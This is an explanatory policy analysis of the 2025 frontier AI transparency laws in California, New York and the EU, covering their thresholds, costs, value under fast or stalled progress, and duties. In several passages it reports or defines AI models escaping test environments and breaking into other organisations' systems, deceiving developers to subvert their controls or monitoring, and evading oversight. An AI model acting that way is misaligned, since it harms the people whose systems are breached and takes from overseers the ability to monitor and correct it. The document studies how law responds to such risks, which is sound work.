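# Frontier AI transparency and incident-reporting laws of 2025: are they worth having whether AI progress speeds up or stalls?

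## The three measures and the question they raise

In 2025 California, New York and the European Union each adopted a measure on what developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence should disclose. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The EU published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Under all three, the largest developers disclose how they manage severe risks, such as help with building a biological weapon or a large autonomous cyberattack, and report serious incidents to a public body. None requires a licence to build a model.

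Supporters regard this as a small burden for useful information. Some also argue that, since nobody can say how fast AI will improve, measures that provide a lot of information for little burden are worth having at any pace of progress. This claim is harder to check than to make, and the first step is to establish what the measures cover.

### Frontier models and training compute

All three measures concern foundation models, which learn from broad data and can serve many purposes, from writing software to answering medical questions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models of their day. Its examples from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. That list was soon out of date. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten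 days in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

A developer needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it, so a statute needs a more precise test than "the most capable" models. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (additions and multiplications, or "floating-point operations") it takes to train a model. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth as many.

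Numbers of this size mean little without an example. For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute with a simple product:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform that many operations if training used 40% of its capacity. The threshold is set so that only a company or state with a very large data centre can reach it. However, its position relative to the industry changes over time. Bommasani and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European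 and American thresholds equals about 20 months of growth.

Compute is useful as a legal test because a developer can estimate it before training begins and because it correlates with performance on benchmarks, as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, points out. But it is a rather crude proxy for danger. It does not account for how many people use a model or for what, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. Developers also now use more compute while a model is answering, which a count of training operations misses. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, one of the report's own examples of a frontier model, fell far below the legal threshold. It has 32 billion parameters, so by the formula above it would need some 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, an implausible amount for a model of that size.

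Outsiders often cannot verify the figure either. Epoch AI found that the developers of several models had published too little for a direct estimate. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold works best as an easily applied first filter and should not be used alone. The two American laws also require annual revenue above $500 million before their heavier duties apply. Even so, Epoch AI expects that any rule of this kind will either cover a large number of models or need a higher threshold over time.

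A threshold determines who must comply, but not what the models will be able to do in three or five years. The trajectory in question here is the path of that capability, which compute tracks only in part. A legislator has to allow for two possibilities. One is a plateau, a lasting slowdown in the growth of the most capable models' abilities, during which existing models may still spread through offices and hospitals. The other is acceleration, in which capability grows at least as fast as it did from 2024 to 2026, possibly because AI systems do more and more of the research behind their successors. The extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over that research entirely and each generation builds a better one.

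### From a veto to three disclosure regimes

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of large models, and the firms that rent them computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the word "trajectory" entered this debate through his veto.

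Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's method. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models could be equally dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He also rejected any solution not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Wiener replied, in a statement on the California State Senate website, that leading AI researchers had helped to write the bill and that it was absurd to suggest it lacked an empirical basis.

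When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he was working with Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, and others on a science-based study of where frontier models were heading, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. They released a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 submissions, and published the California Report on 17 June 2025.

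The report cited considerable progress in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test in their own field, and OpenAI had warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The report contained no forecast of its own. On future progress, the group relied on the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Those experts disagreed on whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and found partial evidence for each view. They described the result as an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may impose useless rules and one that waits for proof may act too late.

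The governor had asked for a trajectory, but Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to make policy without one. They recommend measures that produce evidence, under the motto "trust but verify". The state would trust developers, who hold most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices. It would verify by requiring developers to publish those practices, protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and collecting reports of harm. The group drew partly on the history of tobacco and oil, where companies had internal evidence of harm long before the public did. Several respondents objected to the comparison, arguing that AI developers already publish safety reports that those industries never volunteered. The group also expected the burden to be light, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use and would file incident reports only after an incident.

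An older objection to policies of this type, which the report discusses as "transparency washing", is that disclosure can become a substitute for action. Bommasani and colleagues answer that publication lets journalists, researchers and officials apply pressure, and that governments should plan in advance how they will use what they learn. That is reasonable, but it means the value of disclosure depends on somebody reading the documents and being able to act on them.

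Newsom signed SB 53, also Wiener's bill, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the California Governor's Office presented it as a response to the report's recommendations. SB 53 still singles out models by the scale of their training, which Newsom had criticised in SB 1047, but its duties are lighter, with disclosure in place of prescribed safeguards. The combination is defensible, since a badly placed threshold does less damage when the obligation behind it is modest. The law also directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, which partly meets Newsom's demand that regulation keep pace with the technology.

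New York arrived at a similar law less directly. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed on the condition that lawmakers amend it, objecting in her memorandum to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of 27 March 2026 brought most of the text into line with California's, though Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists a few important differences. The two laws now share their compute and revenue thresholds, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for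 Frontier AI Models* (2026). SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European code came before both signatures and has a different legal footing, because it only describes a way to fulfil duties that the AI Act had already created. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and the Commission received the final text on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright address every provider of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security addresses only the few providers of the most advanced ones. The underlying duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce them a year later for new models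 but must wait until August 2027 for models already on the market.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, that Illinois has since followed California as well. They still consider the pace of AI development profoundly uncertain and give that uncertainty as a reason to gather evidence now.

### Where progress stands in late 2026

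The most detailed recent evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal research data. Capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the commentator Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80% of the speed-up could come from using AI in research. Outsiders cannot verify much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material can be interpreted in several ways. OpenAI's internal figures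 also suggest acceleration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents could complete on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

Close readers of these numbers reach very different conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. After METR's assessment, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, told readers he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, the Swedish news site Omni reports in *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. The technologist Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress is slower. He says that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks in real research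 than the well-known forecasts predict. He finds that this gap is widening.

Much of this dispute depends on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that calls for judgment. METR's update of 20 November contains evidence for both sides. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. But when METR's staff had models design new evaluations, they considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

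None of these sources shows a plateau. Naam calls current capabilities impressive and complains that they are growing more slowly than the forecasts, not that growth has stopped. The plateau case is therefore about the future, but it still matters because statutes tend to outlast trends. Training compute that quadruples every year grows about a thousandfold in five years, and it is far from obvious that money and electricity can keep up. If the gains from automatically checkable tasks also run out before models acquire better judgment, progress could slow suddenly while all three measures are still in force. Lawmakers did not know which path AI would take when they wrote the measures, and they still don't. The question is whether the measures cost little enough and yield enough information to be worth keeping on either path.

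## How to test whether a measure is justified on any trajectory

### Rivals who agreed on disclosure

In October 2024, less than three weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, policy analyst Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment research at OpenAI, published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). They wrote that they still disagreed about the bill but were both deeply uncertain about where AI capabilities were heading, and they cited forecasts ranging from an effect like that of word processing to machines more capable than humans. They favoured transparency because it was "lower-downside" than other potential regulations and more likely to gain wide support. By then, AI companies rarely published their most advanced research, and Ball and Kokotajlo feared that an uninformed public would either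 pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should.

They proposed four measures, none of which would require a regulator to approve anything. The public would learn of a major new capability when a developer first observed it, perhaps through a federal institute that kept the developer's name secret. Developers would publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow, in a document often called a model specification. They would also publish safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. The law would protect employees who reported extreme risks or violations of the law.

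SB 53 only partly follows this plan. It protects some whistleblowers, but its transparency reports are due when a developer deploys a model, which may be long after the developer first sees what the model can do. In the meantime, large developers must send a state office quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The main duties that article lists do not include publishing a model specification or a full safety case. The EU code comes closer on one point because it commits signatories to describing how they intend a model to behave, as Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI points out.

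In November 2025, two groups with a wider disagreement published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo and Lifland had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses human ability. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*, in which AI changes the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The *AI 2027* group gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The two groups nevertheless described many policies as "sensible in any possible future world". They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine systems during training and at the end of it, and safe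 harbors to protect outside researchers.

SB 53 requires no such audits and offers no safe harbor. Wiener had included third-party audits in his earlier bill, SB 1047. In February 2026 he predicted that they could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the argument too. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), it asked for "lightweight and flexible" rules because, it said, methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. It suggested that disclosures could help policymakers decide whether to regulate further. It mentioned several possible thresholds for coverage, including $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The $500 million test in the state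 laws counts only revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a very capable model and avoid most of the obligations. Anthropic also wanted each developer to certify that it was following its own safety framework. SB 53 instead penalises materially false statements about compliance, which has much the same effect if someone checks those statements.

By November 2026, Singer and colleagues could review a year of the Californian law in their Carnegie study. They call the law a critical first step and say three things are still missing: a stronger system of outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement.

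### Two standards and a worked example

Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors make the most demanding claim. To be sensible in any possible world, a measure must have benefits that exceed its costs whether AI progress accelerates or plateaus. We can call such a measure "trajectory-neutral", although none of these authors uses the term. People who disagree about the future of AI can adopt it without first settling who is right.

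In *Radical Optionality* (2026), the fullest published version of the argument, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI make the more modest claim that a policy can be worth its price even if it will probably waste the money. They recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but gather information and hire experts, so that they can regulate competently if they ever need to. Because AI might become the most important invention in history, they reason, a 5% chance of helping justifies a 95% chance of wasting the money. They concede that if progress reached a plateau, their policies "would mostly be redundant".

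The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let C be the cost of a measure for one year, to developers and the state together, and let V be the value of the information it produces in that year. Information has value in this sense only if somebody acts differently because of it:

V = chance that the information changes a decision × gain from the better decision

The decision may be a legislator's, a hospital's, or a developer's, if the company strengthens a safeguard because outsiders will read about it. The information must also be new. If a company would have published the same document without the law, neither the document's benefits nor the cost of writing it should count as effects of the law.

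Both parts of V depend on how AI develops, so V has one value under acceleration, V(A), and another under a plateau, V(P). If q is the probability of acceleration, and a plateau is the only alternative, the two standards are:

trajectory-neutral: V(A) > C and V(P) > C

worth having in expectation: q × V(A) + (1 − q) × V(P) > C

A measure that meets the neutrality standard also passes in expectation, whatever the value of q, but a measure can pass in expectation without meeting the neutrality standard. Suppose a disclosure law costs $10 million a year. Under acceleration, it has a 1% chance of changing a decision, and the better decision is worth $50 billion, perhaps because a government prepares for a dangerous capability in time. V(A) is then $500 million. Under a plateau, there is less to discover and less at stake, so the chance is only 0.2% and the gain $1 billion. V(P) is then $2 million.

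With a 10% chance of acceleration, the law's expected benefit is 0.1 × $500 million + 0.9 × $2 million, or $51.8 million. That is about five times its $10 million cost, so the law is worth having on average. It still fails the neutrality standard, because it returns only $2 million if progress plateaus.

None of these figures is an estimate, but varying them shows which ones matter. The law breaks even when the probability of acceleration is about 1.6%, so someone who puts it at 1% should reject the law, someone who puts it at 5% should support it, and the two still have to argue about forecasts. The result is even more sensitive to the chance of changing a decision. If that chance under acceleration is 0.1% instead of 1%, the average value falls to $6.8 million and the law fails both standards. Nobody has measured this chance for any of the three measures.

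This sensitivity is a reason to be careful with expected-value arguments. If the possible gain is large enough, a tiny and unmeasurable chance of achieving it will justify almost any policy. Winter and Bullock write that their 5% chance would justify the costs a thousand times over. For that to be true of a measure that costs $10 million, the impact would have to be worth $200 billion. An invention as important as the steam engine could easily be worth far more than that, but only the value that a single disclosure law adds is relevant.

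The neutrality standard can also be too strict. Fire insurance fails it because the policyholder loses money in any year without a fire, yet most homeowners buy it. A government could reasonably accept losing $8 million if AI progress plateaus in order to gain $490 million if it accelerates. It should then describe the law as insurance, and not tell sceptics that the law would pay for itself even if progress plateaued.

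The value under a plateau may also be higher than in the example. Evidence that models pose little danger could prevent an unnecessary and expensive law, one of the mistakes that Ball and Kokotajlo hoped an informed public would avoid. Such evidence also helps people recognise a plateau. The Asterisk essay describes ongoing joint work on measurements that would distinguish its two futures early.

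### What agreement among rivals can show

Support for disclosure now extends well beyond these authors. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes "signs of an emerging consensus" around published safety frameworks. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

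This agreement doesn't show that the measures work, since people may support a measure because it is harmless or because each of them expects something different from it. Neither joint proposal contains an estimate of costs or benefits. When Ball and Kokotajlo called transparency "lower-downside", they were comparing it with other regulations. The test above compares it with having no measure at all, and a policy that is better than a licensing system can still fail that test.

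The supporters are also less independent of one another than their differences suggest. Kokotajlo signed both joint proposals. Ball advised on the Carnegie study and now works at OpenAI. Cuéllar, who helped lead the California Report and write the Carnegie study, now works at Anthropic, according to Singer and colleagues' list of contributors. These later jobs do not discredit the earlier work, but documents by overlapping groups are weaker evidence than separate investigations would be. Anthropic was also proposing to make its competitors do what it already did.

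A more serious problem is that neither group in the Asterisk essay expects a plateau. All of them thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and all expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that high scores will quickly lead to automated jobs, but that doubt concerns the effects of capability, not its growth. They and their co-authors do write that transparency is beneficial even if AI never automates its own research. That deserves some weight, but it is a judgement about a world of gradual progress, and is little help to a legislator considering a world in which the best models stop improving.

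The essay grew out of a workshop where three of its authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. If people with such different forecasts support the same policy, a dispute about forecasts is a poor reason to reject it. The case for the policy then depends on its costs and on what people do with the information.

### The charge that disclosure is empty

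A law may cost almost nothing because it requires little change. Much of SB 53 writes into law what the largest companies already claim to do, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, and Winter and Bullock describe the state laws similarly. Some of those existing practices were poor. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who assesses developers' safety work, called most of their voluntary frameworks "inadequate, barely better than nothing" in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, published before the laws took effect.

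Critics in California add that legislators removed much of what would have given the law force. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) complained that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees who qualify for protection. Winter and Bullock, who support the law, confirm that its new protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a danger would have to rely on older Californian law, which protects people who report a legal violation, but Winter and Bullock point out that a model can be dangerous without its developer breaking any law.

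Supporters reply that companies can stop a voluntary practice at any time. Anthropic argues that SB 53 prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition grows. The concern has some basis, since Transformer reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document that normally reports such tests. Under SB 53, a developer that misrepresents its compliance also risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

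This reply is sound, but it reduces the value that can be credited to the law. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers would stop publishing without the law. The law then gets credit for only a fifth of the information's value, which in the example is $100 million under acceleration and $0.4 million under a plateau. The average falls from $51.8 million to about $10.4 million. If the law still adds $10 million in legal and administrative work, its expected benefit barely exceeds its cost. The law does better if companies that would have published anyway incur little extra cost, so the cost estimate has to separate the work the law adds from the work companies would do anyway.

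Wiener also answers the charge by saying that opposition from companies such as OpenAI showed his law was "actually doing something". This is weak evidence, since a company may oppose a law because it is expensive, or because it fears what other states will do next. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and impose heavy compliance burdens. Even if that is right, the law could be burdensome and still useless. Wiener said on the same occasion that it was too soon to judge how well the law worked.

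### Effects on later rules

People who want stricter regulation worry that a legislature will pass a disclosure law and consider the problem solved. They have some evidence for this. While the new transparency bills were still moving through the legislatures, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the turn to transparency was partly a response to the fight over SB 1047. The new bills left out the most controversial provisions of SB 1047, such as liability for developers.

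Winter and Bullock answer that people who favour much stricter rules should support disclosure anyway, because sweeping proposals such as a moratorium on data centres have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. This is a good reply to someone who wants a moratorium, but it is less convincing to someone who wanted disclosure with independent audits, since SB 1047 included audits and passed the legislature before it was vetoed.

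So far, the disclosure law has not stopped California from going further. In September 2026 Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent organisations that evaluate AI models and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to advise him by November on whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept evaluators inside their companies. However, evaluators work under contract to the companies whose products they judge, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described as a possible conflict of interest.

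Opponents of regulation can cite the same events as proof that disclosure is a first step towards heavier rules. Anthropic's position changed considerably in eleven months. In its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is not sufficient" and asked for independent evaluation, risk reports every six months, and some way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. OpenAI then asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

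SB 53 explains at most part of this. OpenAI made its request after models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, and calls for mandatory testing are much older than the law. Winter and Bullock accept that better-equipped regulators might see problems that do not exist, and say that elected officials must supervise those regulators. They add that a power to collect information is hard to abuse. That is true of the disclosure law itself, but the objection concerns the laws that may follow it.

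The two worries are about opposite effects, but one extra term can represent both. This term is the change in the probability of a heavier law multiplied by that law's net value on each path. In the invented example, suppose a heavier law would have a net benefit of $10 billion a year if progress accelerates and a net loss of $2 billion a year if it plateaus. The table shows what happens if disclosure changes the probability of such a law by one percentage point.

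| Net annual value of the disclosure law, in $ million (illustrative) | Acceleration | Plateau | Average with a 10% chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on later rules | 490 | −8 | 41.8 |
| Makes a heavier law more likely | 590 | −28 | 33.8 |
| Makes a heavier law less likely | 390 | 12 | 49.8 |

With these figures, the disclosure law is justified on any trajectory only if it takes the place of stronger regulation, which would be wasted if AI progress stalled. Supporters who present disclosure as the foundation for stricter rules therefore strengthen their case if progress speeds up and weaken it if progress stalls.

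Much would depend on whether a legislature could repeal the heavier law once progress had slowed. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation tends to be difficult to reverse, and they recommend letting an agency update definitions as the technology changes. SB 53 gives no agency that power. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General revise the definitions, but the final version relies on recommendations from the Department of Technology.

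## What California and New York require

The statutes specify how often companies must file, which largely determines the cost of a disclosure law, and who can read the filings, which determines its value. California's text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repealed and replaced the operative part of the original RAISE Act. It became Chapter 96 of the state's laws on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

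Many descriptions of the New York law predate that change or mix the two versions. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, for instance, gives a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and a minimum training cost of $100 million. The final Act contains neither figure. It copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

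Both laws divide companies into two classes. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, including compute from any later fine-tuning it does itself. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer that first passes that figure in 2027 therefore becomes a large one in January 2028. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties, which a state Attorney General can seek.

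### What companies must publish

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model would count as dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the model's parameters). The ten subjects also include the risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

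The law sets no standard for any of this. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could presumably state that it uses no outside assessors and still comply.

Once a company publishes its framework, failing to follow it is a violation, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. The company can also change its promises. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require notice before the change takes effect, so a company could relax a safeguard and tell the public four weeks later.

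Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer's report covers basic product information: the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, so a company that already publishes thorough cards may have little to add.

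A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A model used only by its developer's staff therefore needs no report, however capable it is. Developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, so a company that updates its models in many small steps has some room to set a high threshold.

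Developers may, without official approval, redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 bars all frontier developers, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company would not qualify for this exception if its managers sincerely believed that a safeguard worked but relied on a test they had good reason to know was broken.

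### What companies must tell the state

Other duties produce documents that the public does not see. Large developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform Cal OES in writing. The law requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a company that assessed nothing during a quarter would apparently have nothing to summarise, although its framework must explain how it assesses these risks. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

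Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use of a model was involved. The developer may add information later. Members of the public can report incidents through the same system. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

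Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The law requires no such report on the internal-use summaries, so their contents may never become public in any form.

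A developer could eventually meet California's reporting duty without reporting to the state. Cal OES may designate a federal rule whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's, even if that rule doesn't require any report to California. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated rule then also complies with the state duty.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

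Only four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident under SB 53:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

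Weight theft and loss of control therefore count only if they cause death or bodily injury, though one injured person is enough. A materialised catastrophic risk must also cause harm, but property damage can qualify. Deception counts even if it causes no harm.

The harm from a catastrophic risk must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would not qualify, even though they total $2 billion, because each is far below the threshold. A fall in share prices does not count as damage to property. The definition also excludes the risk from information that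 is publicly accessible in a similar form elsewhere.

These conditions can produce odd results. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone. Because the damage is below $1 billion, on a natural reading the developer has nothing to report unless the model also deceived it in the way described above. If the escape had injured one hospital patient, the developer would have had to report it. If thieves copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the company would have no duty to tell Cal OES until somebody was hurt.

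The deception clause is the state's main way to learn of a danger before it causes harm, but it leaves a lot to the developer's judgement because the law does not define how much catastrophic risk has to increase before the increase is material. The clause does not cover a model that deceives a customer or another company's security staff. The exception for evaluations is fairly narrow. It covers tests designed to elicit deception, so deceptive behaviour that turns up in a test of coding ability, for example, could still be reportable.

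### What the late amendments removed

The bill was considerably stronger for most of its passage. Its author narrowed it to address opponents' concerns before it returned to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 11 September 2025. The committee's staff listed the main changes, including an amendment that limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. The committee did not name the categories, but they probably include weight theft and loss of control.

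The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, or from 2% to 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the new threshold. The requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, was dropped. The exception for good-faith statements was added, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Assessments of risk from internal use, which developers would have had to disclose publicly, became confidential summaries for Cal OES.

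Some of these changes lower companies' costs but yield less information. Raising the revenue threshold spares mid-sized companies most of the work, and requiring that an incident cause harm keeps trivial events out of the reports. Cutting the penalty saves compliant companies nothing and only makes it cheaper to break the law. Making the internal-use summaries confidential probably doesn't reduce the work much, since companies still have to write them, but it prevents journalists and outside researchers from reading them. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with the state, which would be useful if Cal OES has staff who can judge what they read.

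Under the final law, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. A large developer faces the penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The cap applies per violation, but the law does not specify whether a month of non-compliance counts as one violation or thirty.

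### Protection for employees

SB 53's whistleblower rules bind every frontier developer but protect only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these staff for disclosing information, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk or that it has violated the law. The rules protect disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with the power to investigate, but not to the press or Cal OES.

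An employee who sues must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Courts can award legal fees to a successful employee and order temporary relief while the case continues. These rights let employees enforce the law against smaller frontier developers, which the civil penalties do not cover.

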